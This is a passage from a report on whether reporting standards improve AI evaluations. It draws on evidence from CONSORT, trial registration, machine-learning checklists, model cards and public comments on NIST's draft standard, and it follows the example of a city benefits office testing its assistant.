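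Confidentiality may explain why reports include so little about evaluators' access and contracts. Companies usually give outsiders access voluntarily, according to interviews by Staufer and colleagues, so an evaluator may hesitate to insist on publishing terms the company wants to keep private.

The lack of an agreed format probably explains more of the small omissions. If a leaderboard has a column for the score but none for the temperature, the temperature goes unreported even if everyone involved is honest. Formats also differ between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major system cards, wrote in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that OpenAI's cards lack many things found in Anthropic's. When a topic is missing, a reader can't easily tell whether the company found nothing, didn't look or chose not to publish.

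Readers may not finish longer reports, however. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz, who regularly reads these documents for work, admitted skipping parts of a 319-page card. A city official deciding whether to buy an assistant is even less likely to read it all. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers mostly read evaluation reports at a high level. Adding the missing details to the main text could therefore make a report more complete but less useful to these readers.

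*Evaluation Cards* shows the same record in two ways to avoid this. Researchers can see each missing setting, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One policy specialist who tried it said the time saved was "huge", but the team has not yet systematically tested whether readers understand the results better.

### The benefits office's entry

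The office can put a short guide on the first page so that readers can quickly find what they need and see what is missing.

> The office will keep checking all the assistant's replies. This page gives the reasons, and the table below shows where to find the evidence. Page 18 lists what the office has withheld and why. If the office corrects a figure, it will add the date, the old and new figures, and the reason to this page.

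| Question | Pages | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who helped to set the objectives? | 2–4 | The views of residents who are not online |
| What did the office measure? | 5–9 | Whether residents who followed the advice received support |
| How did it carry out the test? | 10–14 | The name of the inference engine, and any repeat runs |
| How long will the results apply? | 15–17 | Earlier tests on which to base a forecast |

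## Do reporting standards make reports better?

A reporting standard could lead evaluators to write fuller reports or run sounder evaluations, or it could help readers trust the right results. Any of these improvements can happen without the others. Suppose the benefits office had entered its grader's instructions in a reporting template without ever asking caseworkers to check the grader's marks. Its report would have been fuller, but the office wouldn't have discovered that the grader passed 30% of wrong answers. A manager who saw the completed template might still have trusted the 83% more.

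Medicine has the longest record on these questions, because researchers and journal editors began working on standard reports of clinical trials in the 1990s.

### Fuller reports in medicine

CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. It has a checklist, a diagram of what happened to the participants, and an explanatory text. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

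One of the five concerned allocation concealment, which means hiding the next participant's treatment from the people who enrol patients. Without it, a doctor could steer healthier patients towards a new drug. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. If 30% of trials in other journals did so, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would. Endorsement made no difference to how well trials described the treatments.

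None of these evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may have had stricter editors. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they sat on CONSORT's executive. The evidence for other guidelines is weaker. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a review of nine guidelines that reached no clear conclusion about endorsement.

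Experiments on the editorial process give a better idea of what works. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts about animal research to normal handling or to a request for a completed checklist. Reporting improved on only one of the checklist's 38 parts. The share of papers that adequately described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. No paper in either group met every requirement. The journal asked authors to list the page where they had covered each item, but nobody checked their answers against the manuscripts.

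Reminding peer reviewers of reporting guidelines did no better. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials with 421 published papers, in which journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. Reports of trial results adequately covered 69% of the items with the email and 67% without it. For trial protocols, the figure was about 46% either way.

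An expert's check had a much clearer effect. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well compared eight items on authors' checklists with their manuscripts and asked the authors for anything missing. The revised papers covered 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 after ordinary peer review. The study had only 24 manuscripts, and the team estimated scores for six that the journal rejected, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The check took 87 minutes per paper on average.

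Forms can improve reports even without an expert if journals enforce them. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved at ten Nature journals after the journals made a checklist compulsory for revised papers. But progress across medicine has been slow. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, published almost 30 years after the first version, still describes the completeness of trial reports as inadequate.

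### Does registration make studies sounder?

A full report helps readers recognize a bad study but doesn't make the study better. Registration could improve the study itself, because researchers who have named their main outcome in advance can't easily swap it for one that turned out well.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been able to choose their main outcome at the end, almost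 half of the later trials might have reported a success.

Registration may not have caused all of this change. Kaplan and Irvin show that tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation, since about 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But they also note that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have had less promising drugs to test. Another reason for doubt is that many of the later trials probably registered after they had begun, since 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000.

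In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. According to the published version of the paper, many registrations have no such plan or are too vague to restrict what researchers do with the data. Careful researchers may also be more likely to write full plans, so the plans may not explain all of the difference.

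The benefits office's plan was too vague in the same way, because it didn't specify what staff would do if the grader turned out to be too lenient.

Even a clear plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to declare any change to their outcomes. Yet 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. Many involved less important outcomes, and authors reported 76% of the primary outcomes correctly. But they also added, on average, more than five new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

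Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Readers would often have been wrong to trust a trial because its journal endorsed CONSORT.

Larger reviews have found similar problems. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies changed at least one primary outcome. Most of the articles didn't record whether the studies disclosed the change, so some may have done so. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 130 of 389 trials that had registered a clear primary outcome in advance changed at least one. In about half of those 130, the authors left out a registered outcome or didn't label it as primary.

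Registration at least let outsiders find these changes, and it seems to do more when somebody reviews the plan. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone has results. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

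### Checklists and model cards in AI

AI conferences have borrowed the checklist from older sciences. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of the conference's reviewers said authors' answers were useful for judging a paper.

The response was better at language-processing conferences. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences, and most reviewers called the checklist useful. The paper also describes a possible increase in how much authors reported after the checklist was introduced.

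Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with all "yes" answers did worse, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of those answers were untrue. The general pattern doesn't prove that the checklist improved the papers, since good papers probably had more to report in the first place. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes ConfReady, a newer tool that uses a language model to help authors draft their answers. It could save honest authors time, but it could also make it harder to tell when a checklist was filled in carelessly.

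Model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model, have spread much further. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Models with more downloads tended to have longer cards, perhaps because popular models attract people willing to write them. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. Detailed cards can attract users, but those users may not have chosen a better model.

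More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, about 60% described unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings. The 90% figure is weak evidence of good documentation, because a card can list a metric and a score without the temperature or the answer limit, which are missing for most published scores.

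There is less evidence on standards specific to AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues used PREP-Eval to find omissions in finished studies, but that doesn't show that evaluators who follow the protocol from the start do better work. The *Evaluation Cards* team has not yet systematically tested whether its format helps readers. Readers could save time with a clear summary and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

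### What did commenters ask NIST to change?

Public comments on NIST's outline show what some future users of the standard want from it. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business association, both commented on 12 September 2025. Hugging Face's comments (2025) focused more on measurement and documentation.

| Request | TechNet | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Hugging Face |
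|---|---|---|---|
| Make adversarial testing, which tries to provoke failures, a core part of the standard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add guidance on AI agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continue testing after release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rules for when to re-evaluate |
| Cover risks from suppliers and components | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a scale for the severity of problems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provide a library of suitable metrics | Yes | No | No |
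| Explain validity, reliability and contamination | No | No | Yes |
| Involve affected communities | No | No | Yes |
| Build on model cards, in formats for people and software | No | No | Yes |
| Help organisations with small budgets | No | No | Yes |

TechNet's letter contains all eight of the Chamber's requests, including those for examples from particular industries and for "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. Because the letters overlap so much, their agreement is little extra evidence for the requests. TechNet also wanted NIST to cover the use of AI to write and run tests, and stressed that the library of metrics TechNet proposed shouldn't become a "rigid, one-size-fits-all checklist".

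The requests about suppliers would help the benefits office most directly. TechNet wants documentation of a model's origin, training data, architecture and components passed along the supply chain. With that documentation, the office could have learned which model its assistant contains without relying on the supplier's goodwill.

Hugging Face has a stake in a standard based on model cards, since it hosts many of them. The idea is still sensible, because evaluators could add results to a document that developers already know how to write. Hugging Face also asked for clear reporting of uncertainty, so that decision-makers don't treat probable results as facts.

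A fourth group wanted a separate document for the most powerful systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) stressed the importance of separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. Its proposal could also benefit small deployers if it kept requirements for frontier laboratories out of the general standard.

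Hugging Face made perhaps the best suggestion, which was that NIST pilot parts of the framework on existing evaluation platforms before finalising it. TechNet, the Chamber and Hugging Face gave reasons for their additions, but none gave evidence that a longer standard would change what evaluators do. The medical trials suggest NIST shouldn't assume it would.

### False assurance, gaming and cost

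Carro and colleagues worry that evaluators can use Eval Factsheets, the questionnaire by Bordes and colleagues, to make questionable work look better afterwards, "giving a false sense of quality". The same criticism applies to any form that evaluators complete at the end. Carro and colleagues propose registering the plan first. That helps, but the *COMPare* audit shows that journals can publish a misleading report even when the original plan is available.

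There is direct evidence that a completed checklist can mislead. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018), Blanco, Biggane and colleagues compared 12 published trials with their authors' checklists. Six trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, but none of their authors used it. Of the other six papers, only one fully matched its checklist on the six items examined. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of a checklist may falsely reassure editors.

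The six missing versions also show how hard it is to keep a template current. CONSORT's organisers had published those versions by 2012, and the authors submitted their papers after May 2015. AI changes faster than clinical trials, and a form from 2020 would probably have no field for an agent's scaffold or its reasoning budget. Standard-setters could keep the lasting questions, such as what evaluators tested and how they scored it, in the main document and put technical settings in a dated list that is easier to revise. They would still have to make sure people used the updated list.

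Rigid forms also encourage gaming. Some authors in the study by Magnusson and colleagues gave the same answer to every question, whether "yes" or "no". A form that asks for evidence is harder to game than one that asks for a tick, but somebody has to check the evidence. Asking for page numbers achieved little in the animal research trial.

That makes the work involved a serious objection. The expert in the 2020 trial needed about 11 minutes for each item. At that rate, checking the 28 fields of an Evaluation Card would take about five hours. A large developer could easily spare that, but a small team may have nobody with the time or the expertise. Carro and colleagues reply that careful documentation can prevent waste and leave materials for later evaluations. The benefits office will reuse its caseworkers' marks if the grader changes, but it still had to pay for them at the start.

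Checking a few items at random is a reasonable compromise. If six of the 28 answers on a form were wrong, a reader who checked five would have about a 73% chance of finding at least one error, and the check would take about an hour. Evaluators who knew that someone would check, but not which items, would also have a reason to get all 28 right.

### What could a small deployer leave out?

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) is an outline that also covers models. In it, the agency asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required, recommended or merely informative. Hugging Face suggested putting most evaluation resources into the applications with the highest stakes. A team using AI to draft meeting notes might need only a half-page report, while an office using it to advise people facing eviction needs a much longer one.

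A small deployer can decide whether to include each item by asking whether a reader might make a different decision without it. This is a better guide than how long the item takes to prepare. The caseworkers' check of the grader was one of the most expensive parts of the office's evaluation, so a manager trying to save money might have cut it first. Relying only on the grader's marks, the office would then have stopped checking routine replies.

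Some items are just as important but take little time to write down: the assistant's version, the test date, the number of questions in each group, the rule for a pass and any changes to the plan.

The office could more safely drop its comparison with a rival assistant, because it isn't choosing a new supplier. It could also leave out the rewritten practice enquiries and the hash of the question file. Readers would then find it harder to understand the questions or to check later that nobody had changed them, but neither of the office's decisions depends on this.

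Consultation and outside review are harder to judge. The office could telephone a few residents instead of inviting 60, and ask the neighbouring city to mark 25 answers instead of 50. It shouldn't drop either completely. Residents asked for a missing deadline to count as a failure, and the reviewers were the only people outside the office who checked the caseworkers' marks.

### The benefits office's entry

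> The office did not use a standard template. Staff spent about 80 hours on the work listed below. A policy officer who took no part in the evaluation picked ten statements at random from this report and checked them against the original records. Nine were correct. The tenth gave the wrong number of practice enquiries, and the office corrected it. The table is for smaller offices that want to run a similar test.

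| Work | Staff hours | Advice to a smaller office |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the version, settings and date | 1 | Keep |
| Counting passes separately for routine and complex enquiries | 1 | Keep |
| Having two caseworkers mark 200 answers | 20 | Keep, because this reversed the decision on routine replies |
| Listing changes to the plan | 2 | Keep |
| Agreeing what would trigger a new test | 2 | Keep |
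| Consulting residents, caseworkers and others | 24 | Shorten |
| Arranging the outside review | 12 | Shorten |
| Comparing the assistant with a rival | 10 | Drop unless the office is choosing a supplier |
| Preparing the hash and the practice enquiries for publication | 8 | Drop |
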